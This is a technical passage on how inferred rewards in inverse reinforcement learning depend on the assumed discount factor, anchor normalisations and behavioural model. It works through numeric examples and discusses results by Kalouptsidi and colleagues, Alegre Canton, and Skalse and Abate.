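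The weighting also matters when behaviour changes over time. Suppose the learner practises in 95% of the first ten sessions and 85% of all later ones. A higher γ gives the later sessions more weight, so the fitted practice rate falls from 91.5% at γ = 0.9 to 89.0% at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.9, the estimate of θ is 2.64 and its slope with respect to γ is −8.5. About a third of that slope comes from the learner's assumed patience. The rest comes from the change in session weights and would disappear if the criterion weighted all sessions equally.

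An analyst therefore needs to know which criterion the software uses. With a discounted criterion, the fitted rate also depends on where the record begins. If the observer had missed the first ten sessions, the fitted rate would be 85% at every γ.

### Which statement about values should the analyst test?

The size of a weight, such as θ = 2.441, depends on the scale of the noise and is hard to interpret alone. A reader who wants to know what the learner values is probably more interested in whether the learner likes being skilled, how much the learner would give up to be skilled, or what the learner would do in a different environment. The answers can differ greatly in how sensitive they are to γ.

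The sign of θ is the result least sensitive to γ in this example. Since θ = (ln 9)/γ, it is positive at every γ between 0 and 1, though it nearly doubles as γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The sign is only this stable because we assume that being skilled is the only reward. In the earlier example, where the learner could also like or dislike practice itself, the inferred reward of practising changed sign at γ = 0.861.

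The sign of a weight has no useful derivative because it stays constant until it jumps, but the analyst can use the slope of the weight to estimate where the jump happens. A straight line from the current estimate reaches zero at γ − θ/S. In the one-weight example this is 1.8, which is impossible for a discount factor. In the earlier example it is 0.861, which is exact because the reward there was linear in γ.

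Elasticities are misleading when an estimate is near zero, so they are a poor guide to its sign. For the earlier reward of practising while unskilled, the elasticity is about −636 at γ = 0.86, where the reward is 0.002. Lau's alternative is a semi-elasticity, the change in the estimate's own units for a 1% change in the fixed parameter. Here it is −0.014, and it stays finite as the reward passes through zero.

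The table compares some other statements an observer could make about the one-weight learner.

| Statement | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on being skilled | 4.39 | 2.44 | 2.31 |
| Value of a skilled session in pounds | 5.88 | 3.27 | 3.10 |
| Advantage of always practising over always resting, per session | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Chance of practising if skill arrives ten sessions later | 50% | 70% | 80% |

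Expressing the value in pounds requires extra data. Suppose a teacher sometimes pays the learner £1 immediately for practising, and the practice rate in those sessions is 95%. The payment raises the log-odds from ln 9 to ln 19, so an immediate pound has a weight of 0.747 at any γ. Dividing θ by this weight removes the arbitrary scale of the noise, but the ratio still has an elasticity of −1, as θ does, because it compares a delayed reward with an immediate one.

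A ratio of two rewards with the same delay is more robust. Suppose a different learner divides their time between piano (60%), chess (30%) and rest (10%), and each activity brings its own kind of skill in the next session. The weights are (ln 6)/γ for piano skill and (ln 3)/γ for chess skill. γ cancels in the ratio, so piano skill is worth 1.63 times as much as chess skill whatever discount factor the observer assumes.

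This ranking can reverse when the delays differ. If chess skill took three sessions to arrive, its weight would be ln 3/γ³. Piano skill would still have the larger weight at γ = 0.9 (1.99 versus 1.51), but chess skill would have the larger weight for any γ below 0.783. To test a ranking, the analyst should therefore compute the slope of the difference between the two weights.

Rankings of whole policies need more care because γ is also used to evaluate each policy. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that two rewards that differ only by potential shaping at one discount factor can rank policies differently at another.

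Some comparisons of policies, however, don't require the analyst to single out a reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the observed policy can replace the unknown reward when comparing the values of two policies at a given γ. For our learner, always practising scores ln 0.9 per session and always resting scores ln 0.1, a difference of ln 9. The total discounted advantage is ln 9/(1 − γ), which doubles between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95, while the advantage per session, in the third row of the table, doesn't change. Whether the comparison appears sensitive to γ therefore depends on which of the two the analyst reports.

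The last row concerns behaviour in a new environment where skill arrives k sessions after practice. The log-odds of practising there are γᵏθ, which equals γᵏ⁻¹ ln 9. As γ rises, the inferred weight θ falls, but γᵏ rises faster when k > 1, and the elasticity of the log-odds with respect to γ is k − 1. At k = 1 the new environment is the same as the old one, so the predicted practice rate is 90% for any γ. At k = 10 the elasticity is 9, and applying the chain rule at γ = 0.9 gives a predicted practice rate of 79% at γ = 0.95, close to the exact 80%.

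*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) warns more generally that some environments amplify small disagreements between the learned and the true reward. An analyst who plans to use an inferred reward in a new environment should therefore test the predicted behaviour there, even if the slope for the weights is small.

### Smooth methods and flat directions

Lau's conditions, smoothness and a unique solution inside the allowed range, apply here too. Causal-entropy IRL with linear rewards comes closest to guaranteeing them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that its loss is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at an inferior local solution. They also show that the ordinary likelihood is equivalent to this loss when data are unlimited, but the likelihood is generally not convex when data are finite and transitions are random. In that case the two methods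 can give different estimates and different slopes, and a slope from the likelihood describes only the solution the search found.

A convex problem can have more than one solution. Suppose the observer of the one-weight learner adds a second weight, θ₂, for the act of practising. The log-odds are now θ₂ + γθ in both states, so a single practice rate can't separate the two weights. Lowering θ by 1 and raising θ₂ by γ leaves behaviour unchanged, which is another case of potential shaping. The likelihood is flat in that direction, so L_θθ has no inverse. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the flat directions of the causal-entropy loss are exactly the directions that behaviour cannot identify.

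A failed inversion is a useful warning, but software often hides it by adding a small penalty on the squared weights. The penalty selects the smallest weights that fit. At γ = 0.9 these are 1.09 for being skilled and 1.21 for practising. The slope of the weight on being skilled is then +0.13, compared with −2.71 when there was only one weight. The record is the same, and the new slope mostly reflects how the penalty divides credit between the two weights. Before computing S, the observer should remove the flat direction with a defensible normalisation or choose a target that doesn't depend on that direction.

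Methods that use the ordinary Bellman equation have a different problem. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (2017) applies the softmax rule to optimal values and points out that the maximum over actions prevents ordinary differentiation, because it has a kink wherever two actions tie for best. The slope usually exists between kinks, but a straight-line approximation can fail as soon as a change in γ carries the solution past one.

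### Bayesian methods

Bayesian IRL produces a probability distribution over rewards, called the posterior, which combines the likelihood with the analyst's prior beliefs. When γ changes, the whole posterior shifts. The analyst can measure the shift in any average taken over the posterior, such as the mean weight. If h(θ) is the quantity of interest, and neither h nor the prior depends directly on γ, differentiating the posterior average gives

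d E[h]/dγ = Cov(h, L_γ)

where L_γ is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to γ at fixed θ, and the covariance is over the posterior. Bayesian programs usually work by drawing many samples of θ, so the analyst only has to compute L_γ for each sample and see how it varies with h. This needs no inverse matrix and no unique best estimate. It also handles signs well, because the probability that a weight is positive normally changes smoothly even though the sign itself jumps.

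A strong prior can make the results look more robust than they are. Suppose the observer of the 100 sessions has a normal prior for θ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable value at γ = 0.9 falls from 2.44 to 2.17, and its slope shrinks from −2.71 to −1.92. The slope shrinks because the prior pulls the estimate toward 0, not because the observer has learned more about the learner's patience. It is therefore worth computing the slope under a weaker prior too.

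Gleave and Toyer note that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments, such as those with few states. The covariance formula is easy to use once the samples exist, but producing them is hard in larger problems.

### Linear programmes and maximum margins

Ng and Russell's original approach looks for a reward that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by as much as possible, subject to limits on the reward's size. This is a linear programme, so its solutions tend to lie at corners of the allowed range. As γ changes, the solution can stay at one corner and then jump to another.

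Suppose the learner always practises, and an analyst restricts θ to values between −1 and 1. The analyst chooses the θ that maximises

γθ − 0.9|θ|

The first term is the advantage of practising and the second is a penalty that favours small rewards. The solution is θ = 1 for any γ above 0.9 and θ = 0 for any γ below 0.9. At exactly 0.9, every θ from 0 to 1 is equally good. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so an analyst who assumed γ = 0.91 and computed only the slope would conclude that the discount factor doesn't matter. But at γ = 0.89, the method would infer that the learner doesn't value skill at all.

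Maximum-margin methods choose weights that separate the demonstrated behaviour from competing policies by the widest margin. Only the closest competing policies affect the weights. A small change in γ can make a different policy one of the closest, and the weights may then change direction or jump. For both families, the analyst should solve the problem at many values of γ and report where the answer changes. Linear programmes are usually quick to solve, so this is often practical when the number of states is moderate.

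### Neural-network rewards

Modern IRL methods often represent the reward with a neural network, whose parameters have no individual meaning. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the reward function. A slope for a single parameter is useless, so the target has to be something the network produces, such as the difference in reward between two actions or the predicted behaviour in a new environment.

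The curvature matrix, L_θθ, is also enormous. For a reward function with 360 million parameters, the size of the one in Google Maps, it would have about 130 quadrillion entries. Programs can avoid storing it by computing only its products with vectors and solving the linear equations step by step. But networks usually have many nearly flat directions, in which a tiny numerical error can change the solution a lot. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (2024) faces a similar problem when one agent sets incentives for another, and warns that computing and inverting the curvature can take a lot of computation and be unstable. It avoids the inversion by using the softmax formula to differentiate the policy directly, but the measure here would still need L_θθ because the reward weights themselves come from a fitting procedure.

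Adding a small number to the diagonal of the curvature matrix stabilises the calculation. Like the penalty on the learner's two weights, this number affects how a change in γ is divided between parameters that the data can't separate. The analyst can try several values of this number and keep only the slopes that hardly change.

The formula for S assumes a zero gradient, but researchers commonly stop training a network before the gradient reaches zero, to prevent overfitting. Networks also have many solutions that fit about equally well, so if an analyst trains a new network from scratch at another γ, part of the difference in the inferred reward may come from the new random starting point. The analyst can make a fairer comparison by training several networks at each γ, with the same set of starting points, and checking whether the differences between discount factors exceed the differences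 between networks at the same γ. This takes much more computing time than calculating a slope, but is probably more trustworthy for a large network.

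## How much does the answer depend on the other assumptions held fixed?

An analyst can get a slope of zero for an inferred reward with respect to γ from any record by choosing a particular normalisation, so a zero slope alone doesn't show that the assumed discount factor doesn't matter.

The log-policy reward from the machine example, r(s, a) = log π(a | s), fits the observed behaviour at every γ. If every state has a value of zero, then Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + γ · 0 = log π(a | s). Taking the logarithm of the summed exponentials gives V(s) = log Σₐ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0, which matches the assumed value, and the softmax rule returns the observed policy. Since γ only multiplies zero, this holds for any γ, and the reward's derivative with respect to γ is zero.

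Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log-policy reward is the true reward after potential shaping, with the agent's value function as the potential Φ. This shaping includes all of the agent's expected future value in the immediate reward, so no future value remains for γ to discount.

For the learner who practises 80% of the time when unskilled and 96% when skilled, setting the reward of resting to zero gave a slope of −ln 5, or −1.609. The log-policy reward gives a slope of zero from the same record. The two normalisations differ in how much more the learner likes resting when skilled than when unskilled. Call this difference δ. The zero anchor sets δ to 0. The log-policy reward gives resting ln 0.2 in the unskilled state and ln 0.04 in the skilled one, so δ is −ln 5. For any δ, the reward of practising over resting while unskilled is

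ln 4 − γ(ln 5 + δ)

and its slope is −(ln 5 + δ). The table uses γ = 0.9 for the third and fifth columns. The last column is the predicted chance that an unskilled learner practises in a final session, when skill has no further use.

| δ | Slope with respect to γ | Reward of practising over resting, unskilled | γ at which it changes sign | Practises in final session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.609 (log-policy) | 0 | 1.386 | none | 80% |
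| −0.5 | −1.109 | 0.388 | none | 60% |
| 0 (zero anchor) | −1.609 | −0.062 | 0.861 | 48% |
| 0.5 | −2.109 | −0.512 | 0.657 | 37% |

Every row fits the record perfectly at every γ. If the learner actually likes resting as much in one state as in the other and has a γ of 0.9, the log-policy reward overstates practice in the final session by 32 percentage points, and trying other values of γ would not reveal the error.

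The breakdown point of 0.861 therefore also depends on the anchor. At γ = 0.95, the conclusion that the unskilled learner dislikes practising fails if resting is just 0.15 worse when skilled.

### A wrong anchor can fit perfectly

Few analysts would present log π as a person's values, but an ordinary anchor can have the same effect. With the anchor taken from the firm's accounts, the inferred cost of repairing the wearing machine was 1 at γ = 0.9. With the zero anchor, it is 0.67 at every γ, because the firm repairs equally often in both conditions. An analyst who used the zero anchor would report that the result is completely robust to the discount factor, even though the inferred cost is a third too low.

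Rawat and Rust call the assumption of a known anchor reward "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, predictions for a changed environment may fail even though the inferred reward fits the observed behaviour perfectly. Rewards that differ by potential shaping produce the same behaviour only under the original transition probabilities.

Suppose the firm replaces its machine with the slower-wearing one described earlier, on which a repair has a smaller future benefit at γ = 0.9. With the correct rewards, the predicted repair rate falls from 34% to 29%. An analyst who uses the zero anchor still predicts 34%, because they believe the firm doesn't care about the machine's condition.

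The zero anchor also mispredicts the effect of a subsidy that pays half the cost of each repair. It gives a repair rate of 42%, while the correct rewards give 46%. If the subsidy is a fixed 0.5 per repair, both give 46%.

### Predictions that do not need the true reward

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, explain why one prediction survives a wrong anchor and the other doesn't. They write the reward of each action a in terms of the anchor's reward:

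rₐ = Aₐr₀ + bₐ, where Aₐ = (I − γPₐ)(I − γP₀)⁻¹

At a given γ, the analyst can compute Aₐ and bₐ from the record, but the anchor's reward r₀ is free. A prediction is identified if it is the same for every r₀, which can happen even when the rewards are not identified.

The analyst can calculate from the record how much more reward the agent would collect by always taking action a than by always taking the anchor action. A fixed payment changes this difference by a known amount, so the analyst can predict the new behaviour without knowing r₀. A percentage subsidy changes it by an amount that depends on the level of the reward, which the analyst cannot determine from the record.

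Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate both cases with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. The firm pays an entry cost to start and a fixed cost in each later period that it stays active, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. The discount factor is 0.95. Researchers can't determine all three amounts from the record, so they usually set the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. The table shows what each of these assumptions implies, and how likely the firm is to enter when demand is low.

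| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Chance of entry, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance of entry, subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance of entry, subsidy of 10% of entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

In the true model, the entry cost is 9, so a 10% subsidy is the same as the fixed subsidy of 0.9. The fixed subsidy has the same predicted effect under all three sets of costs. But when the scrap value is set to zero instead of 10, the inferred entry cost falls by the discounted scrap value, to 9 − 0.95 × 10 = −0.5. Entry then appears to pay the firm 0.5, and a 10% "subsidy" takes away some of that payment. The model therefore predicts that the 10% subsidy reduces entry, when it actually increases it.

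Setting the fixed cost to zero causes a larger error because the firm pays that cost in every period it remains active. An error of 5.5 per period adds up to 5.5/(1 − 0.95), or 110, which is exactly how much the inferred scrap value exceeds the true one. At γ = 0.99 the same error would add up to 550, so the size of the error from a wrong anchor depends on the assumed discount factor.

Several other kinds of prediction are still identified. An analyst can predict behaviour after removing an action, if the transitions for the other actions stay the same, or after multiplying every reward by the same number. Behaviour is usually not identified after giving one group the rewards of another or changing the transition probabilities, unless the analyst knows more about the rewards. In the entry example, the researcher can predict the effect of a change in how demand evolves because they already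 know the profit at each level of demand.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also examine Rust's prediction of how many bus engines Zurcher would replace at other prices. If the model let replacement costs vary with mileage, the data would not identify the prediction for an equal percentage rise in all of them. Rust obtained an answer by assuming that the replacement cost is the same at every mileage and fixing the operating cost of a new engine.

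An analyst might also want to predict what the agent would do if it became more or less patient. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that this is identified only if Aₐ is the same at both discount factors, which will rarely hold when actions affect the next state. For example, if the learner stopped caring about the future, they would choose by immediate reward alone, as in the final session, and the table of anchors gives figures from 37% to 80% for that case.

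Predicting welfare, meaning how much better or worse off the agent would be, is harder still, because identifying the agent's new behaviour is necessary but not enough. The welfare effects of fixed payments can still be identified, but those of percentage changes cannot.

The 2026 paper by Kalouptsidi and colleagues describes the set of predictions that the record pins down to a single answer as narrow.

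### What a correct prediction says about values

These results make it harder to defend an inferred reward by pointing to its predictions. Suppose a teacher starts deducting 1 unit of reward for each practice session. At γ = 0.9, the zero anchor and the log-policy reward both predict that the learner will practise 52% of the time when unskilled. A correct prediction would not help an observer tell which reward is right, even though one implies that an unskilled learner slightly dislikes practice and the other implies a strong liking for it.

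Van der Laan and colleagues use the log-policy reward to compare policies and to predict behaviour after some options disappear. An analyst who only needs the prediction can avoid the argument about values. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that the comparisons are unsafe under a different discount factor or different transition probabilities.

A prediction that doesn't depend on the anchor can still depend on γ. If the observer assumes γ = 0, the predicted practice rate under the charge is 60% instead of 52%, again with either reward. At γ = 0.99 it is 51%, so this prediction is only mildly sensitive to the discount factor within the usual range. The prediction for the final session is sensitive to both the anchor and γ.

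An analyst who interprets the reward itself as a value has to defend both γ and δ, because the statement "the learner dislikes practising while unskilled" depends on the two together.

### Choosing which parameters to fix

When the analyst has some freedom over what to fix, sensitivity can guide the choice. Alegre Canton (2026), in *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models*, proposes a single number, K, for comparing the options. If the target parameter is one number and the analyst fixes one parameter, then

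K = |slope of the target| × (width of the plausible range for the fixed parameter)

The slope comes from Jørgensen's formula, with the other parameters re-estimated. When several parameters are fixed, K is, to a first approximation, the largest change in the target that a combined error of a standard size can cause. If each fixed parameter is off by 5% of its plausible range, the target can move by about 0.05K. The rule is to fix the set of parameters with the smallest K, as long as the data can determine the rest. If the data can determine all the parameters, the analyst should fix none of them, which makes K zero.

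K depends on the scale chosen for errors. Suppose the observer considers values of the discount factor γ between 0.9 and 0.99 plausible, and values of the anchor δ between −0.5 and 0.5. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0, the inferred reward of practising over resting has a slope of −1.609 with respect to γ and −0.9 with respect to δ. Multiplying the size of each slope by the width of the plausible range gives 0.14 for γ and 0.9 for δ, so the anchor looks about six times as important as the discount factor. If the observer thought γ could be anything from 0 to 1, the figure for γ would rise to 1.61 and the discount factor would look more important than the anchor.

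K also depends on the reference point, the set of parameter values at which the analyst computes the slopes. At γ = 0.5, the slope with respect to δ would be −0.5 instead of −0.9. Alegre Canton takes the reference point from a first estimation and requires it to satisfy the model's equations, which lets the analyst compare many choices without re-estimating the model for each.

### Scrap values and fixed costs

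Alegre Canton applies the idea to the entry model above to predict the firm's chance of being active under a 20% tax on the operating profit of an active firm. The prediction barely changes with the error in the assumed scrap value but changes steeply with the error in the assumed fixed cost.

The difference comes from the model's algebra. Fixed payments have the same effect under every anchor, so the choice of anchor can change only the size of the tax, which is 20% of profit after the fixed cost. An error of 1 in the assumed scrap value changes the inferred fixed cost by 1 − γ, or 0.05, and the tax by 0.01. An error of 1 in the assumed fixed cost changes the tax by 0.2, 20 times as much. Of the 14 earlier studies that Alegre Canton lists, ten anchor on the scrap value and four on the fixed cost.

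### An application to monetary policy

The main application uses Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson's 2018 model of how the US economy responds to Federal Reserve announcements. The target is the information effect, estimated at 0.675, which measures how far an announcement changes people's beliefs about the state of the economy. Of the model's ten main parameters, Nakamura and Steinsson estimated four and fixed six.

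Alegre Canton finds that the data can support 60 ways of dividing the parameters. The table compares the best and worst of these with the original division. The original narrowly concerns the same target, but it fails the test of whether the data can determine the estimated parameters.

| Choice of fixed parameters | K | Information effect after errors of 5% of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive | 0.06 | 0.67 to 0.68 |
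| Original | 1.82 | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| Most sensitive | 11.07 | 0.12 to 1.23 |

The least sensitive choice fixes the discount factor and three other parameters. The discount factor accounts for 99.6% of the little sensitivity that remains. This choice may be the least sensitive only because Alegre Canton allows the discount factor a narrow range, 0.987 to 0.997 per quarter. But it remains the least sensitive until the lower end of that range falls to about 0.945, which would imply an annual interest rate above 23%. The most sensitive choices fix how long a monetary shock lasts.

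In simulations, the least sensitive choice also had the smallest bias for errors of 5%, 10% and 15% of the range. Increasing the sample size from 150 to 500 hardly changed the bias of the original choice.

The rest of the ranking was less reliable for larger errors. The fourth-best choice has a K of 0.38, about a fifth of the original's. Its bias was less than half the original's with errors of 5%, but about 60% larger with errors of 15%. K is calculated from slopes, which can be misleading away from the reference point, as they were for the bus engines.

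### Least sensitive or most accurate?

A sceptic could object that this rule lets an analyst who wants a robust-looking result search for the normalisation with the flattest curve. If γ is the only assumption tested, the log-policy reward will always have the flattest curve.

The objection is right about that case, but the problem is that the analysis tests only γ. In the learner's table, the slope with respect to δ is −γ in every row, including the row where the slope with respect to γ is zero. Choosing δ = −ln 5 therefore hides the dependence on the discount factor but leaves the dependence on δ as large as before. An analyst who also tests the fixed parameter δ, over a range that reflects the real uncertainty about it, can't make the uncertainty disappear by choosing a particular value of δ.

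Even then, a small K means only that an error of a given size would do little harm, and the actual error may be large. In the entry model, the predicted effect of the 10% subsidy is 20 times less sensitive to the scrap value than to the fixed cost. Yet setting the scrap value to zero reversed the predicted effect, because the true value was 10. Alegre Canton accepts that the method suits small or moderate errors, and that the plausible ranges are part of the economic argument. Zero is often a convenient anchor, but that is no reason to believe the true value is close to it.

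Outside evidence is the better defence of an anchor. Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested one in a study of whether American landowners plant crops. The usual assumption was that leaving a field out of crops has no switching cost, whatever its previous use. They replaced this assumption with data on farmland sales, using a field's price to measure its value to the owner, V in the soft Bellman equation. The data were inconsistent with the assumed switching cost of zero.

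| Average switching cost, dollars per acre | Zero anchor | With land prices |
|---|---|---|
| Planting crops, field in crops last year | 722 | 1,229 |
| Planting crops after one year out | 2,584 | 1,119 |
| Planting crops after two or more years out | 5,071 | 4,530 |
| Taking a field out of crops | 0 | 2,380 |

With the zero anchor, planting seems to get steadily more expensive the longer a field lies idle. With land prices instead, a single year out of crops adds nothing to the cost of planting, which fits the old practice of resting a field for a year, although the margins of error are wide. The two versions predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite responses to a tax on fertiliser, which raises the cost of replanting.

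Using land prices requires assuming that buyers pay exactly what a field is worth to its owner. But the prices are evidence about V from outside the record of choices, and similar evidence could decide between the learner's two possible rewards. At every γ, the zero anchor implies that starting a session skilled is worth 1.609 more to the learner than starting unskilled, while the log-policy reward implies that the two are worth the same. An observer could tell the rewards apart by finding out what the learner would give up to start the next session skilled, but not by watching more practice sessions.

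## Can a tiny error in the discount factor produce a large error in the inferred reward?

It can, if the analyst puts no limits on what the true reward function might be. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the error in the inferred reward can be very large however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. The slopes in the earlier sections were finite. For the unskilled learner, an error of 0.01 in γ changed the inferred reward of practising by only 0.016. The results differ because they cover different sets of reward functions.

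### When does a model count as robust?

Skalse and Abate call any rule that turns a reward function into a policy a behavioural model. The softmax rule with γ = 0.90 is one behavioural model, and the same rule with γ = 0.91 is another. Suppose the agent follows model g but the analyst assumes model f. An agent with the true reward R* then behaves according to g(R*), and the analyst looks for a reward R that satisfies f(R) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate say that f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

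- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
- The model f can produce every policy that g can produce.
- The models f and g differ.

The first condition guarantees that the inferred reward is close to the true one, whatever the true one is. The second requires the same accuracy when the analyst's model is correct. The third ensures that the assumed model can explain any behaviour the analyst observes.

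All of this depends on how we measure distance. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had only allowed two rewards to be equivalent or not, so that a trivial error and a disastrous one counted the same. Their 2024 paper uses the STARC distance instead, which takes three steps to compute:

1. For each reward, consider every reward that differs from it by potential shaping, or by moving reward between possible next states without changing the average. Keep the smallest of these, measured by the sum of squares.
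2. Divide the result by its length, so that only its direction is left.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two directions.

The distance is 0 when both rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. It depends on the transition probabilities and on a discount factor, which need not be the agent's or the analyst's. A small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing one reward instead of the other.

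If the angle between the two directions is φ, the distance is sin(φ/2), so a distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but a right angle gives 0.71. A distance of 0.5 is still a poor result, because a reward that treats all policies as equally good is exactly that far from every reward that doesn't. An analyst could therefore always get that close by reporting that the agent is indifferent between all policies.

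### The theorem

The theorem applies to any behavioural model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping with the model's own discount factor, including perfectly optimal behaviour, Boltzmann rationality and causal-entropy IRL. The theorem also requires that the agent's actions affect the next state somewhere in the environment. Under these conditions, if the analyst assumes γ₁ and the agent uses a different γ₂, the analyst's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This is true however close γ₁ and γ₂ are, and whichever discount factor we use to measure the distance.

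Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors in the transition probabilities. Errors in the scale of the noise are harmless by this measure because they only rescale the inferred reward. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate call the result for γ surprising, since researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

The proof rests on potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged only at the discount factor that appears in it. A shaping term made for γ = 0.90 can be split into two parts:

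0.90Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) = [0.91Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)] − 0.01Φ(next state)

An agent with γ = 0.91 is indifferent to the part in brackets, but the last part is a real change in its reward. If Φ(next state) is 1,000, that change is 10. Φ can be any number, so the change can be arbitrarily large.

An example in the appendix of the 2024 paper has three states. The agent starts in s₀ and can go straight to s₂ or visit s₁ on the way. Suppose it gets 5 for going from s₀ to s₁ and nothing for any other move, so it prefers the detour by 5. Now suppose the reward from s₀ to s₁ rises by 900 and the reward from s₁ to s₂ falls by 1,000. At γ = 0.90, the two changes cancel because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, and the agent still prefers the detour by 5. At γ = 0.91, they add up to −10, so the agent prefers the direct route by 5.

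A loan has the same structure. Borrowing £900 and repaying £1,000 one period later has a net present value of £0 at γ = 0.90 and −£10 at γ = 0.91.

A change of 0.01 in γ can reverse the behaviour a reward produces. The learner who practises 90% of the time has a γ of 0.90 and gets a reward of 2.441 for each session spent skilled. Adding a shaping term in which Φ is 1,000 for the skilled state and 0 for the unskilled one doesn't change how often the learner practises. But if a planner used this new reward with γ = 0.91, its log-odds of practising would be 0.91 × 2.441 − 10, or about −7.8, and it would practise 0.04% of the time. With Φ = −1,000 for the skilled state, it would practise more than 99.999% of the time.

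To derive the figure of 0.5, suppose the agent uses γ = 0.90, the analyst assumes 0.91, and we measure distance at 0.91. Suppose also that the true reward could be either the shaping term alone or its negative. The agent behaves the same way under both, as if it had no preferences. But at γ = 0.91 the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1. The analyst sees the same behaviour in both cases and has no reason to infer different rewards, and no single inferred reward can be closer than 0.5 to both.

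### How this fits with a finite slope

The learner who practises 80% of the time when unskilled and 96% when skilled had a slope of −(ln 5 + δ) in the unskilled state, where δ is how much more the learner likes resting when skilled than when unskilled. Adding the shaping term with Φ = 1,000 to the zero-anchor reward lowers the reward of resting while skilled by 1,000, so δ falls from 0 to −1,000 and the slope becomes about 998. An error of 0.01 in γ then changes the inferred reward by about 10, the same amount as before.

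The slope is therefore finite for every value of δ, but no single bound holds for all values. The derivative describes one estimate under one normalisation, whereas the theorem covers the worst case over every reward function the agent might have. If an observer could show that δ lies between −5 and 5, an error of 0.01 in γ would change the inferred reward by at most 0.07.

The agent's true reward may contain a large shaping term even if the analyst's normalisation excludes one from the inferred reward. An analyst who relies on a small slope is therefore also assuming that the agent's true reward satisfies the normalisation.

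### How far does it help to restrict the rewards?

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* suggests that analysts may be able to avoid the theorem by restricting the rewards they consider to a set with no such pairs. It adds that this isn't straightforward, because the set must still contain the true reward. The longer paper by Skalse and Abate reports that adding assumptions about the true reward leaves their analysis largely unchanged.

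The table shows the largest STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards in the learner's environment under several restrictions, when the learner uses γ = 0.90 and the analyst assumes 0.91.

| What the analyst knows about the true reward | Largest STARC distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| No single reward exceeds a certain size | 1 |
| Resting has a known reward that differs between the two states | 1 |
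| Resting has a reward of zero in both states | 0.007 |
| The reward depends only on the state | 0 |

Limiting the size of the reward doesn't help because the STARC distance doesn't depend on it. With Φ = 1 instead of 1,000, the leftover reward is only 0.01. For a learner with no other rewards, it would change the practice rate by a quarter of a percentage point but still reverse the ranking of policies.

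The distance in the third row is large only for learners who are almost indifferent between practising and resting. Suppose the observer knows that being skilled is worth 2.441 per session, whatever the learner does in that session, and wants to infer the penalty for practising. If the learner practises 50.5% of the time, an observer who assumes 0.91 overestimates this penalty by 0.024, or about 1%. That error would matter little to an analyst who cares about its size, but it is just enough to turn a slight preference for practising into a slight preference for resting, so the STARC distance jumps from 0 to 1.

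With the zero anchor, a tiny error in γ produces only a small error in the inferred reward. Raising the assumed γ by 0.01 lowers both inferred rewards of practising by 0.01 times the gap in −log π(rest) between the two states. That gap is never larger than the difference between the two rewards. The error is therefore at most 1% of that difference, which the analyst infers correctly at any γ, and the direction of the reward barely changes. For the learner who practises 80% of the time in one state and 96% in the other, the distance is 0.002. Even assuming γ = 0 would put the analyst only 0.13 from the truth.

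A similar bound holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions, as long as the anchor's reward really is zero everywhere. The inferred rewards then change by at most a constant times their own size times the error in γ. The constant depends on the environment and can become very large as γ approaches 1.

The last row shows the learner with a single reward for being skilled. The inferred weight has the right sign at every γ, so the distance is zero, although the weight is off by about 1%.

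Restrictions therefore help when they exclude shaping terms, and the two that work here are both common in practice. But each assumes something about the agent that may be false. In the farmland study, land prices contradicted the zero anchor. A narrow set of rewards can also violate the third condition for robustness. For example, no reward that depends only on the state can make the learner practise 80% of the time in one state and 96% in the other. The analyst would see a poor fit in that case, but a false anchor doesn't produce one.

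### A more hopeful result

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan ask whether a better model of human behaviour leads to a better estimate of the reward. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and assumed policies at the true reward. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the person gives to an action and the probability that the model gives to it. It is zero when the two policies are the same. They then show that, on average over datasets,

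‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

where θ* contains the true reward weights and θ̂ the inferred ones.

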